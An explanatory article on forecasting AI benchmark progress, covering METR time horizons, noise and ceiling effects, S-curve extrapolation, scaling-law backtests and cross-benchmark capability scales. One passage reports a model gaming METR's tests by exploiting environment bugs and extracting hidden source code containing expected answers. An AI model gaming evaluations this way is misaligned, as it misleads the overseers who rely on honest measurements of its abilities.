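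Almost all of that drop came from RE-Bench, where all five of METR's tasks are public. On one of them, the success rate went from 0% for the previous model, Opus 4.5, to 100% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at this kind of optimisation problem. METR suspects the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can move the result, which is plausible but still a reason to doubt the 12-hour figure.

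### The highest score is usually too high

Forecasts of frontier AI usually start from the best score so far, which tends to be too high because of chance. Suppose ten models take a 40-task benchmark, and each would solve 50% of such tasks in the long run. If the errors in their scores are independent, the highest score will average about 62%, which is about 1.5 standard errors too high. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 because the models all face the same tasks, the highest score will still be about 9 points too high on average.

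A record score tends to overstate a model's ability, because the top scorer among many models was probably also lucky. If someone reruns the record-holder on new questions, its score will probably drop. If the outcome being forecast is also a record score, it will tend to be inflated too, and the two excesses partly cancel, provided that about as many models compete each time.

For the ECI, Epoch AI uses each model's highest score on each benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort, to capture the upper end of what the model can do. This reduces the effect of poor elicitation, but it also introduces some error by favouring lucky runs.

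The same effect applies to METR's task lengths. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. When nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length, and 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of four. Many of the longest recorded times are therefore probably too high.

To estimate how much noise in the task lengths affects its time horizons, METR added more noise, measured how far the horizons moved, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This reduced the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR warns against relying on that figure, and for frontier models it can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

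Some scores are also missing. Lee notes that AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU results, presumably because the scores have stopped improving. METR says its list of time horizons is not a complete record of the most capable models, and it publishes a horizon only when it is confident in the estimate. The data may therefore omit models that are especially hard to measure.

### Near the ceiling

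METR first put the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours, according to Aigazine. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which lowered the estimate to 12 hours. Lee gives the new interval as 5 to 66 hours.

To find where a model's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which take a person at most about 30 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the original estimate to around 8 or 20 hours.

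With so little data on long tasks, the estimated horizon also depends on short tasks that should be irrelevant. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better. The horizon fell because occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve less steep, so that it reached 50% at a longer task length.

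For Opus 4.6, other reasonable curves gave 50% horizons that varied by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that varied by a factor of about 2. The direction of the error in the 80% horizon is also disputed. METR found that alternative curves mostly raise recent models' 80% horizons, in some cases doubling them. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that those horizons are already about ten times too high because tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, and the hard ones lower the length at which a model reaches 80% by more than the easy ones raise it.

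With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended mainly on how METR (2026) scored cheating. In METR's tests, the model sometimes exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden strategies. On one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The detected cheating rate was higher than for any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR gives three values for the 50% horizon, depending on how it counts the attempts that involved cheating:

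- as failures, which is its standard rule: 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours
- left out of the data: 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours
- as successes: more than 270 hours

The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Going from 11.3 to 270 hours would take over two and a half years at the seven-month doubling time from METR's original paper, or about a year and a half if horizons doubled every four months.

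Counting all cheating attempts as failures can make the horizon too short, because the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives credit for work the model didn't do, and leaving them out removes all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most. METR doesn't consider any of the three resulting values robust. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That is probably right, but because the judgment relied partly on the trend, a forecaster can't use Sol as independent evidence that the trend has continued.

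METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The values above for Opus 4.6 and Sol come from the older set of tasks, so they aren't directly comparable with that figure.

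### Which errors shrink with more data

More runs reduce the error from chance in individual answers. More tasks reduce that error too, along with the error from which questions the benchmark happens to contain. Longer tasks help when a model scores near the benchmark's ceiling. When METR (2026) expanded its suite in January, it raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

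But METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 tasks. If its researchers tend to overestimate how long such work takes, adding more tasks with estimated times will narrow the interval around the wrong number. A larger sample also won't correct errors caused by a weak setup, leaked answers or a bad rule for scoring cheating.

Adding tasks to a benchmark doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of setup, just as averaging polls doesn't remove the errors they share. Suppose that different reasonable setups move a model's score by a standard deviation of 5 points (an invented figure), and chance adds a standard error of 1.8 points on 500 tasks. The combined error is $\sqrt{5^2 + 1.8^2}$, or 5.3 points. With 5,000 tasks, it would still be 5.0, so the money would be better spent on trying several setups.

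Some persistent errors have little effect on a trend, however. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, and the doubling time doesn't change. In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data, treating the human times as uncertain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks. That error would grow with task length, so it could change the doubling time, and ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test it.

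### What noise does to a mapping

Random errors in past readings don't simply average out when someone fits a line through them. They make the line too flat. Suppose the true relationship between a model's real ability $T$ and the outcome $Y$ has slope $b$, but the forecaster sees only a noisy reading $X = T + e$. If the noise is unrelated to both ability and outcome, the fitted slope will on average be

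$$\frac{\text{Cov}(X,Y)}{\text{Var}(X)} = b \times \frac{\text{Var}(T)}{\text{Var}(T)+\text{Var}(e)}$$

Noise in early scores spreads them out without making the later outcomes vary any more, so the same rise in outcomes covers a wider range of scores and the fitted line is flatter. If the variance of the noise is a quarter of the variance of the true scores, the slope shrinks to 1/1.25, or 0.8, of its real value. Adding more past cases doesn't correct the slope and only makes the forecaster more certain of the wrong value.

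On an ordinary small benchmark of 40 tasks, with scores near 50%, chance alone gives a noise variance of about 0.1 on the logit scale. If the models' true scores mostly lie between 35% and 65%, their variance is about 0.4, so the slope would keep about 80% of its real value. With 500 tasks, it would keep 98%.

The flatter slope is still the right one for forecasting from a new score that is as noisy as the old ones. Part of any unusually high score is probably luck, and the fitted line already allows for that. Dividing the slope by 0.8 to correct for noise would make these forecasts worse. But it is a mistake to fit a line to small, noisy benchmarks and apply it to a large, precise one, or to treat the flat slope as evidence that ability hardly matters.

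Unlike noise in the predictor, noise in the outcome doesn't flatten the slope on average. It scatters the points vertically, which makes the slope less certain. This is one reason METR's doubling time is more reliable than its individual horizons, since the trend line is fitted to noisy horizons against release dates that are known exactly.

A forecaster can estimate the noise by running the same models twice. The variance of the difference between two independent runs is twice the variance of the noise in one run. But reruns with the same tasks and tools capture only random variation in individual answers, not errors from the choice of questions or from elicitation, so the true slope could be steeper than the corrected one.

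The flattening is worst for the low scores that early forecasts rely on. With the same 40 tasks and the same true variance of 0.4, scores near 5% have a noise variance of about 0.53, which shrinks the estimated slope to about 43% of its true value.

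## Extending a benchmark's own curve forward

The most direct way to forecast a benchmark score is to fit a curve to the scores so far and extend it to a later date. Forecasters usually choose an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its upper limit.

### Why scores follow an S-curve

A straight line can't work for long, because no score can go above 100%. More fundamentally, the curve is S-shaped because tasks differ in difficulty.

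Suppose each task has a difficulty $d$, and a model solves every task whose difficulty is below its capability $\theta$. Its score is then the share of tasks with $d < \theta$. Many benchmarks have a few easy tasks, many medium ones and a few very hard ones. As models improve, they solve the easy tasks first, then gain quickly on the medium ones, then slow down because few unsolved tasks remain.

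If the difficulties follow a logistic distribution (a bell shape much like the normal one) with centre $\mu$ and spread $s$, and capability grows by a constant amount $g$ per year, the score over time is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + bt)}}, \qquad b = \frac{g}{s}$$

This is the same kind of curve that METR fits to its tasks, except that $t$ is the calendar date instead of task length. On the logit scale it is a straight line, $\text{logit}(p) = a + bt$, so a forecaster can convert the scores to logits, fit a line and convert back.

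The slope $b$ depends on how fast AI improves and on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, scores will rise from 10% to 90% quickly even if AI progress is ordinary. A steep curve on one test is therefore weak evidence that progress has accelerated, and its slope may be wrong for the next test.

The bell shape is not guaranteed either. Scores on a benchmark with 80 moderate tasks and 20 far harder ones would rise to 80%, stall, and rise again later. A forecaster who had seen only the first half of that history could not predict the stall.

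The same formula works with computing power in place of the date. Researchers count the arithmetic operations used to train a model, in units called FLOP, and take the logarithm, so each tenfold increase in computing power adds the same amount to the logit. If computing power grows by a constant factor each year, its logarithm grows linearly, so this version also gives an S-curve over time. Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power of large training runs doubles about every nine months, or grows tenfold about every two and a half years. But models trained with the same computing power also get better over time, because developers find better algorithms and data. Only the version based on the date captures these improvements.

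### A forecast from two scores

Suppose the best score on a benchmark was 20% in January and 50% in July. The logits of these scores are −1.39 and 0, so the logit rose by 1.39 in six months. Another six months at the same rate would bring it to 1.39, which is a score of 80%.

The forecast changes if the January score was a little different:

| January | July | Forecast after 6 more months | Forecast after 12 more months |
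|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 50% | 85% | 97% |
| 20% | 50% | 80% | 94% |
| 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

A higher first score lowers the forecast, because it means progress was slower. Those 5-point differences are also smaller than the sampling error on a small benchmark. With 40 tasks, a score of 20% has a standard error of 6.3 points.

A straight line through 20% and 50% would also reach 80% after six months, because an S-curve is symmetric around its midpoint. Checking the forecasts the following January would therefore not reveal which curve was right. The two forecasts separate only later, when the line reaches 110% after a year.

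At low scores, the choice of curve affects even short-term forecasts. If a benchmark score rises from 5% to 20% in six months, a straight line predicts 35% after another six months, while the S-curve predicts 54%. The S-curve forecast is also very sensitive to small changes in the first score. On a 40-task benchmark, 5% and 20% are two and eight solved tasks. If the first model had solved one task instead of two, the forecast would be 71%, and if it had solved three, the forecast would be 44%.

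Two scores also aren't enough to estimate the forecast's likely error, because a curve with two adjustable parameters passes exactly through both.

### Ceilings below 100%

Faulty questions can put the highest possible score well below 100%. If the ceiling is $L$, the curve becomes

$$p(t) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-(a+bt)}}$$

and the forecaster divides each score by $L$ before taking the logit. For the benchmark that went from 20% to 50%, the ceiling makes a large difference:

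| Ceiling | Forecast after 6 more months | Forecast after 12 more months |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 94% |
| 84% | 73% | 81% |
| 57% | 56% | 57% |

The 84% and 57% are the ceilings worked out earlier for SWE-bench Verified and the old Tiers 1 to 3 of FrontierMath, respectively. The July score of 50% on FrontierMath was only 7 percentage points below the ceiling.

A forecaster can't determine the ceiling from early scores. When scores are far below the ceiling, the formula is roughly $p \approx L e^{a} e^{bt}$, which is exponential growth. A higher $L$ with a lower $a$ gives the same values, so the forecaster can't estimate $L$ separately from $a$. For example, scores of 1%, 2% and 4% at equal intervals fit an S-curve with a ceiling of 100% almost perfectly, and they fit one with a ceiling of 57% almost as well. Five intervals later, the first curve reaches about 59% and the second about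 42%. The forecaster would learn far more about the ceiling by checking a sample of the questions for errors than by getting another early score.

Multiple-choice tests also have a floor. Guessing gets 25% on questions with four options, so a model that scores 30% has covered only 5 of the 75 points between guessing and a perfect score. On a curve that starts from zero, the same model would appear to be 30% of the way up.

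RE-Bench scores are relative to a human expert baseline of 1 rather than percentages, and a model can score above 1. Pimpale and colleagues set the ceiling at 1.67, the average of the benchmark makers' estimates of the best achievable score on each task.

### Owen's backtest with computing power

In Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), David Owen tested how well computing power predicts scores on MMLU and on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied language tasks. He used 36 models of different sizes from 11 designs, covering a 100,000-fold range of computing power.

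Raw computing power isn't quite comparable between models. Developers can spend it on a bigger model or on more training text, and some combinations are more efficient than others. Owen therefore started with the *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). Researchers had already found that loss falls in a regular way:

$$\mathcal{L}(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

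Here $N$ is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, $D$ is the amount of training text, and $E$ is the loss that would remain however large $N$ and $D$ became. Owen used a formula of this kind to estimate each model's loss. He then calculated how much computing power an efficient developer would have needed to reach that loss, and called this the scaled compute.

Next he fitted an S-curve from scaled compute to benchmark score, leaving out the most powerful models, and compared the curve's predictions with those models' scores. When he predicted across a tenfold increase in computing power, his predictions for a whole benchmark were off by 6 percentage points on average. The error grew gradually as he predicted further ahead.

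If the misses are roughly normally distributed, an average miss of 6 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7.5 points. If the curve predicts 70% for a model with ten times the computing power, the model's chance of reaching 80% is then $1 - \Phi(10/7.5)$, or about 9%.

Single tasks were less predictable. The error was below 10% for more than half of them, but much larger for some, especially multiple-choice tasks. The predictions still beat both chance and a simple average for each task. Whole benchmarks are probably easier to predict because sudden jumps on single tasks come at different levels of computing power, so the average over many tasks rises smoothly.

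Owen also found it hard to predict far ahead with this method when all the available scores were low, for the same reason that one task out of 40 could move the forecast above so much.

He estimated that BIG-Bench scores would pass the human level of 80% at about $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, with a 90% chance of passing it by $5 \times 10^{26}$. The second figure is about eight times the first, a gap of more than two years if computing power doubles every nine months. Even a fairly precise forecast in FLOP can therefore leave a wide range of dates.

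Owen's test is also easier than a real forecast in one respect. He held out the models with the most scaled compute, which were not necessarily the newest. Some models he used for fitting could have come out after the ones he predicted and benefited from better methods that a forecaster at the time wouldn't have seen.

### Six methods compared

Pimpale and colleagues instead held out the newest models. They also wanted to predict the frontier, the best score at a given date or level of computing power, rather than a typical model's score.

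Their simplest methods go straight from an input $x$ to the benchmark score $y$. The input is either the release date or the logarithm of scaled compute, and with $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ the formula is the logistic curve again:

$$y = \sigma(ax + b)$$

The other methods first predict a general measure of capability $z$ with a straight line, and then convert it into a benchmark score:

$$z = cx + d, \qquad y = \sigma(ez + f)$$

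They tried two such measures. One is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The other is the first principal component (PC-1), the weighted combination of benchmark scores that best captures how models differ. It accounts for around 80% of the variation in scores and serves much the same purpose as the ECI.

Two inputs and three routes (direct, through Elo or through PC-1) make six methods. Substituting the first equation of the two-step method into the second gives

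$$y = \sigma\big(ec\,x + (ed + f)\big)$$

so the longer route also produces an ordinary logistic curve. Its advantage has to come from the data. A forecaster using the direct method can fit the curve only to the record scores on one benchmark. With two steps, the trend in capability comes from other benchmarks or from user ratings, and the conversion to a score can use every model, including those that never held a record.

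For the backtest, Pimpale and colleagues took 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of results for open models, and six of its benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. The test used an *expanding window*:

1. fit on the first group, predict the second
2. fit on the first two groups, predict the third
3. fit on the first three groups, predict the fourth

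When they predicted scores on a benchmark through PC-1, they calculated PC-1 without that benchmark so that its scores would not leak into the prediction.

The errors for frontier models, as the square root of the average squared error, were:

| Route to the benchmark score | From computing power | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

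An error of 0.082 is 8.2 percentage points. Using the date to predict PC-1, and then PC-1 to predict the score, was about a third more accurate than predicting the score from the date alone.

The ranking is less certain than the table makes it look. Forecasting through Elo gave the second-best result when starting from the date and by far the worst when starting from computing power, even though the second step is the same in both. That difference could be real, but it could also be noise.

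There are few frontier models to test on because a model joins the frontier only by beating every earlier model. If 38 models came out in random order with no trend, only about four would set a record on average. A rising trend produces more records, but still a small part of the total. Pimpale and colleagues had to ignore any group that contained no frontier models, and they warn that the errors are probably noisy.

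Some of the test periods were also as short as two months, so the 8.2-point error applies to forecasts a few months ahead. Errors over a year or two could be much larger. None of the six methods simply repeated the current record as its forecast. Doing so might work quite well over two months, so the backtest can't show how much the curves improve on it.

To forecast SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench, Pimpale and colleagues used the date and Elo. They chose this second-best method because companies no longer publish the computing power behind most frontier models, and many of those models lack the benchmark results needed for PC-1. Almost all of them have Elo ratings. However, a rating has meaning only relative to the other models in the pool, which keeps changing.

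Their forecasts of when a score would reach a given level had long tails towards later dates. The time to gain a further 2 units on the logit scale is $2/b$, where $b$ is the slope. If the estimated slope is 1 per year, that takes two years. If the true slope is 1.5, it takes 16 months, and if it is 0.5, it takes four years. An error of the same size therefore moves the date much further when the true slope is lower than estimated. For RE-Bench, where they had scores for only eight models, the 95% interval for matching the expert baseline ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

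### Does the curve stay in place?

A curve fitted to computing power is useful for forecasting only if next year's models get about the same score from the same amount of computing. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested this on thousands of open models. With $z$ for the logarithm of training compute, they fitted

$$q(z) = y_0 + L\,\sigma(a + bz)$$

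where $y_0$ is the floor and $y_0 + L$ is the ceiling. They placed the curve so that 98% of models at each level of computing power would score below it. It therefore estimates what a skilled developer can get out of a given budget, without relying on a single lucky record. At $10^{24}$ FLOP, for example, it gives 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems.

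They divided the models into four periods between 2022 and March 2025, fitted the curve to each of the first three periods, and checked it against the next period. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%.

That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even a curve that was much too high, with every model below it, would miss the target by only 2 points. Another measure, which depends on how far the scores are from the curve, is better evidence, and it was also stable on those four benchmarks. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the S-curve's coverage error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored computing power.

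Maths was the main exception. In the earliest test, more of the newer models than expected scored above the curve on MATH. In a separate analysis by model size, the best attainable MATH score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% over the period of the data. The equivalent score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that relies mostly on knowledge, rose from 15% to 52%.

The researchers also tested about 2,400 more models released up to March 2026. The old curves still sat above the best new scores, with the main exceptions again on MATH. This supports the S-curve on knowledge tests, but the four-period test covered only levels of computing power that both the old and the new models had used. The test therefore shows that the curve mostly stayed in place, but provides little evidence of how well it extends to bigger models.

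### Predicting a large model from small ones

A company that is about to train a large model can first train a series of small models by the same method, fit a curve to their results and extend it to predict the large model's results. This way, the company doesn't have to wait for rivals to release models, and it avoids mixing data from different training methods and test setups.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known example of extending a curve forward. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss with the formula $L(C) = aC^b + c$, where $C$ is computing power, $b$ is negative and $c$ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computing power. The company fitted the formula to models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's computing power and made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began. The final loss was very close to the prediction.

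OpenAI then tried to predict a capability. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems in Python, and the pass rate on a problem is the share of attempts that solve it. For a set of problems $P$, the formula was

$$-\mathbb{E}_P[\log(\text{pass rate})] = \alpha C^{-k}$$

The left side is zero if the model always succeeds and grows as it fails more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it equals 2 for a model with a thousandth of the final computing power, and that $k$ is 0.1. Increasing computing power a thousandfold divides the left side by $1000^{0.1}$, or about 2, so it falls to 1. The typical pass rate then rises from 14% ($e^{-2}$) to 37% ($e^{-1}$).

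The company based its predictions on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and registered those predictions before GPT-4 had finished training. It sorted the problems into six groups by how well the smaller models did. The report shows the result for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. Predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

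This is impressive over a factor of a thousand, and registering the predictions makes it much more convincing. But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, because the formula only works for problems that each small model solves at least some of the time. The method therefore can't predict when a model will first do something that no smaller model could do, which is what people most want to know about dangerous capabilities. OpenAI also kept GPT-4's size and computing power secret, so nobody outside the company could repeat the calculation.

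Extending the trend would have failed on one task in the report, Hindsight Neglect. The task is to judge whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds at the time and regardless of how it turned out. It came from a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, and several of OpenAI's earlier models did get worse at it as they grew. A forecaster who followed those models would have predicted an even lower score for GPT-4, but GPT-4 reversed the decline.

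Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested a similar formula on the Pythia models, which anyone can download. The family has eight sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, with saved copies from different stages of training. They used 128 school maths problems and 128 competition problems as benchmarks. They fitted the curve to models trained with less compute, predicted the score of the one trained with the most, and repeated this as they added models trained with more compute to the fit.

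On the school problems, the predictions became reliable only once the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the target's computing power. The error then levelled off at about 10% of the negative log pass rate. For a model with a true pass rate of 5%, that error would give a forecast of roughly 3.7% or 6.7%. OpenAI extrapolated further, across a factor of 1,000 in computing power, but OpenAI had chosen its problems to suit the formula and had built its training system to behave predictably.

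They also tried to predict the pass rate from the probability that a model assigns to a correct worked solution. The fitted values in that formula stabilized much sooner, with models trained on up to 100,000 times less compute than the target, but the predictions were about as accurate as the others. To use the formula before training the large model, a forecaster would also have to predict the probability it will assign to those solutions.

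### Why task scores are harder to predict than loss

Loss depends only on how much probability the model gives to the correct text. A score on a multiple-choice question also depends on how much it gives to each wrong answer. Suppose a question has four choices and the model gives the correct one 40%. If it divides the other 60% evenly, each wrong answer gets 20% and the model is marked right. If one wrong answer gets 50%, the model is marked wrong, even though the correct answer still has 40%.

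Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how much this reduces predictability. They ran five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and followed each question through the steps from raw probability to final score. For each question, they calculated how closely the result tracked computing power across the models in a family.

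On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the logarithm of the correct answer's probability had a correlation above 0.75 with computing power for about 90% of the questions. Rescaling the probabilities so that the available options added up to 100% reduced that share to about 40%. Scoring answers as right or wrong lowered the correlations further. Using the Brier score instead didn't restore them, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers.

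These fluctuations don't necessarily cancel out over many questions. When probability moves from one wrong answer to another, the mark changes only if one of them had a probability close to or above the correct answer's. A forecaster would therefore need to predict the probability of each wrong answer on each question, not just their average. The researchers found hints that this might be possible but left it to future work.

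Their explanation is convincing for multiple choice. It doesn't directly apply to SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, which don't offer a list of answers, but all-or-nothing marking can cause a similar problem on long tasks. If a task has 20 steps and failing any one of them fails the task, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 12% of such tasks, while a model that does so 97% of the time completes 54%. The improvement on each step is modest and could be steady, but the score more than quadruples.

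### How often the curves fit

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how scores changed as loss fell. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy to use or showed no trend.

The 39% is the share of tasks that Lourie and colleagues counted as predictable, meaning that the score was close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. It is not a success rate for S-curves, because they counted sudden breakthroughs as failures and some of those could follow an S-curve. A forecaster with data from only the flat part of the curve wouldn't know it, though. Owen found errors below 10% on more than half of single tasks, but he used a different standard, so the two results don't conflict. Both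 suggest that whole benchmarks are safer to forecast than single tasks.

The same task can also show different trends in different studies. Ten of the tasks appeared in a second study that trained its own models, and Lourie and colleagues show three whose trends differed between the two. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one study and improved steadily in the other. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the trend disappeared in the second study because its models were too similar in loss. A company that finds a good curve on its own models therefore can't assume that a rival's models will follow it.

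All of this comes from two sets of models, and better techniques might raise the 39%. On a related problem, earlier researchers had concluded that very small models don't follow regular laws even for loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) suggests that they hadn't tuned their small models enough. Small models are much more sensitive than large ones to the settings a developer chooses before training, such as how fast the model learns. With 4 combinations of settings at each size, the law was invisible. With 64 it was clear but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate.

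Doing that many runs is feasible because the models are tiny. Training one model with a billion parameters takes about as much compute as training 65,536 models with 4 million parameters each.

The fitted curves were reliable only up to about ten times the size of the models used to fit them. Beyond that, the prediction depends mostly on the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and estimates of that loss varied widely from one sample of runs to another. Estimating a benchmark's ceiling from early scores presents the same difficulty.

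The assumption about remaining loss, the loss that persists however large a network gets, can even change which of two designs looks better. Lourie, Cho and colleagues compared two placements for normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a network stable. The earlier placement worked better at the sizes they trained. When they fitted a separate remaining loss for each design, the extended curves eventually crossed and the later placement did better. When they assumed the same remaining loss for both, the earlier placement stayed ahead.

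The 2026 work shows that small models can be useful for predicting loss, but it does not overturn the finding on task scores. It cites the 39% figure and avoids the problem with task scores by comparing designs on loss alone.

### Changes in training method

A curve fitted to small models' benchmark scores predicts the scores of larger models only if they are trained the same way.

The training data is one example. When the data stays the same, models with equal loss have about equal capabilities, even if their size and design differ. Lourie and colleagues warn that this stops being true when the data changes, and that small experiments then predict large results poorly. In the 2025 paper, either of two training collections could look better on a question-answering test called CoQA, depending on whether the researchers measured loss on web text or on computer code.

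Another gap comes from the training that developers do after a model has learned to predict text, for instance to make it follow instructions or reason at length. Zhang and colleagues compared models before and after this stage. The early versions were already close to the best that later training achieved on knowledge tests, but far below it on maths and instruction-following. A curve fitted to the early versions would leave out much of the improvement on maths.

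Reasoning models may be an even bigger change. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, gets better answers by using more compute while it works on a problem, and the usual figures for training compute don't include this extra compute. Pimpale and colleagues fitted almost all their curves to models from before this change, and say that progress could be faster than they forecast.

A company can try a method on small models only after someone has invented it, and it also needs to know whether the benefit grows or shrinks with size. The earlier placement of those stabilising layers helps most in deep networks, which are expensive to train. The results of one influential 2019 study favoured the earlier placement in most settings but the later one for translation with plentiful data, and researchers took nearly three years to settle the matter.

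Curves based on release date crudely allow for new methods. Past scores include the effect of whatever developers invented during those years, so extending the curve assumes that equally useful inventions will keep arriving at the same rate. This is probably why release date did better than computing power in two of the three comparisons by Pimpale and colleagues, although it is hard to be sure with so few frontier models. If the next invention is much more useful than usual, a forecast based on release date will also be too low.

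## Putting different benchmarks on one scale and predicting one measure from another

A curve fitted to one benchmark stops being useful once the best models score near the benchmark's ceiling. This often happens within a year or two of release, and sometimes within months, so a benchmark used for a three-year forecast will usually reach that point before the forecast period ends.

Each benchmark covers only part of the range of model ability. WinoGrande, an older test of everyday reasoning, is so easy that o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right, even though o3 is the better model. FrontierMath is so hard that early models would all score zero. But if some models have taken both an easy test and a harder one, a forecaster can use their scores to put both tests on one longer scale. Ho and colleagues did this for 38 benchmarks, and the ECI uses their method.

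### How the scale works

The formula assigns each AI model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same logistic curve as before. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope is steep if the benchmark's tasks are about equally hard. Only the scores on the left side of the equation are known, and a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce them.

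On the logit scale the formula is a straight line, $\text{logit(score)} = \alpha_b(C_m - D_b)$, so a small example can be solved by hand. Suppose three models have these (invented) scores:

| Model | Easy test A | Hard test B |
|---|---|---|
| X | 73% | 12% |
| Y | 88% | 50% |
| Z | not tested | 88% |

The logits of 12%, 50%, 73% and 88% are about −2, 0, 1 and 2. We can choose test A as the reference, with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. X then has a capability of 1 and Y a capability of 2.

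Capability rises by 1 from X to Y, and the logit on test B rises by 2, so B has a slope of 2. Y scores 50% on B, so B's difficulty equals Y's capability, which is 2. Z has a logit of 2 on B, so $2 = 2(C_Z - 2)$ and Z's capability is 3. The formula also predicts that Z would score about 95% on test A, which Z never took.

X and Y let us put the two tests on one scale. With only one of them, we would have one equation for B's two unknowns, which isn't enough to solve for both. With neither, we could move B and Z up or down the scale together without changing any predicted score.

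Small errors in the linking scores can matter a lot. If Y had scored 90.5% instead of 88% on test A, which is nearly saturated, its capability would be 2.25. B's slope would then be 1.6 and its difficulty 2.25, and Z's capability would be 3.5 instead of 3, even though Z never took test A. Any test linked to B through Z would inherit the error.

Choosing test A as the reference was arbitrary, but some choice is necessary because the predictions stay the same if we add the same number to every capability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. The ECI fixes the scores of two AI models instead.

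The real dataset is much larger than this example but has many gaps. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models, about a fifth of what they would have if every model had been tested on every benchmark. They excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because those models do little to link the benchmarks.

### Forecasts from the combined scale

Once the models are on one scale, a forecaster can fit a line to the capability of the best models over time, extend it, and convert the result back into a benchmark score. Suppose the best model has a capability of 3, and a new benchmark has a difficulty of 3.5 and a slope of 2. The best score today is $\sigma(-1)$, or 27%. If capability grows by 0.55 a year, the average rate that Ho and colleagues found, next year's best score will be $\sigma(0.1)$, or 52%. The forecaster needs only enough results on the new benchmark to estimate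 its difficulty and slope, not a history of scores.

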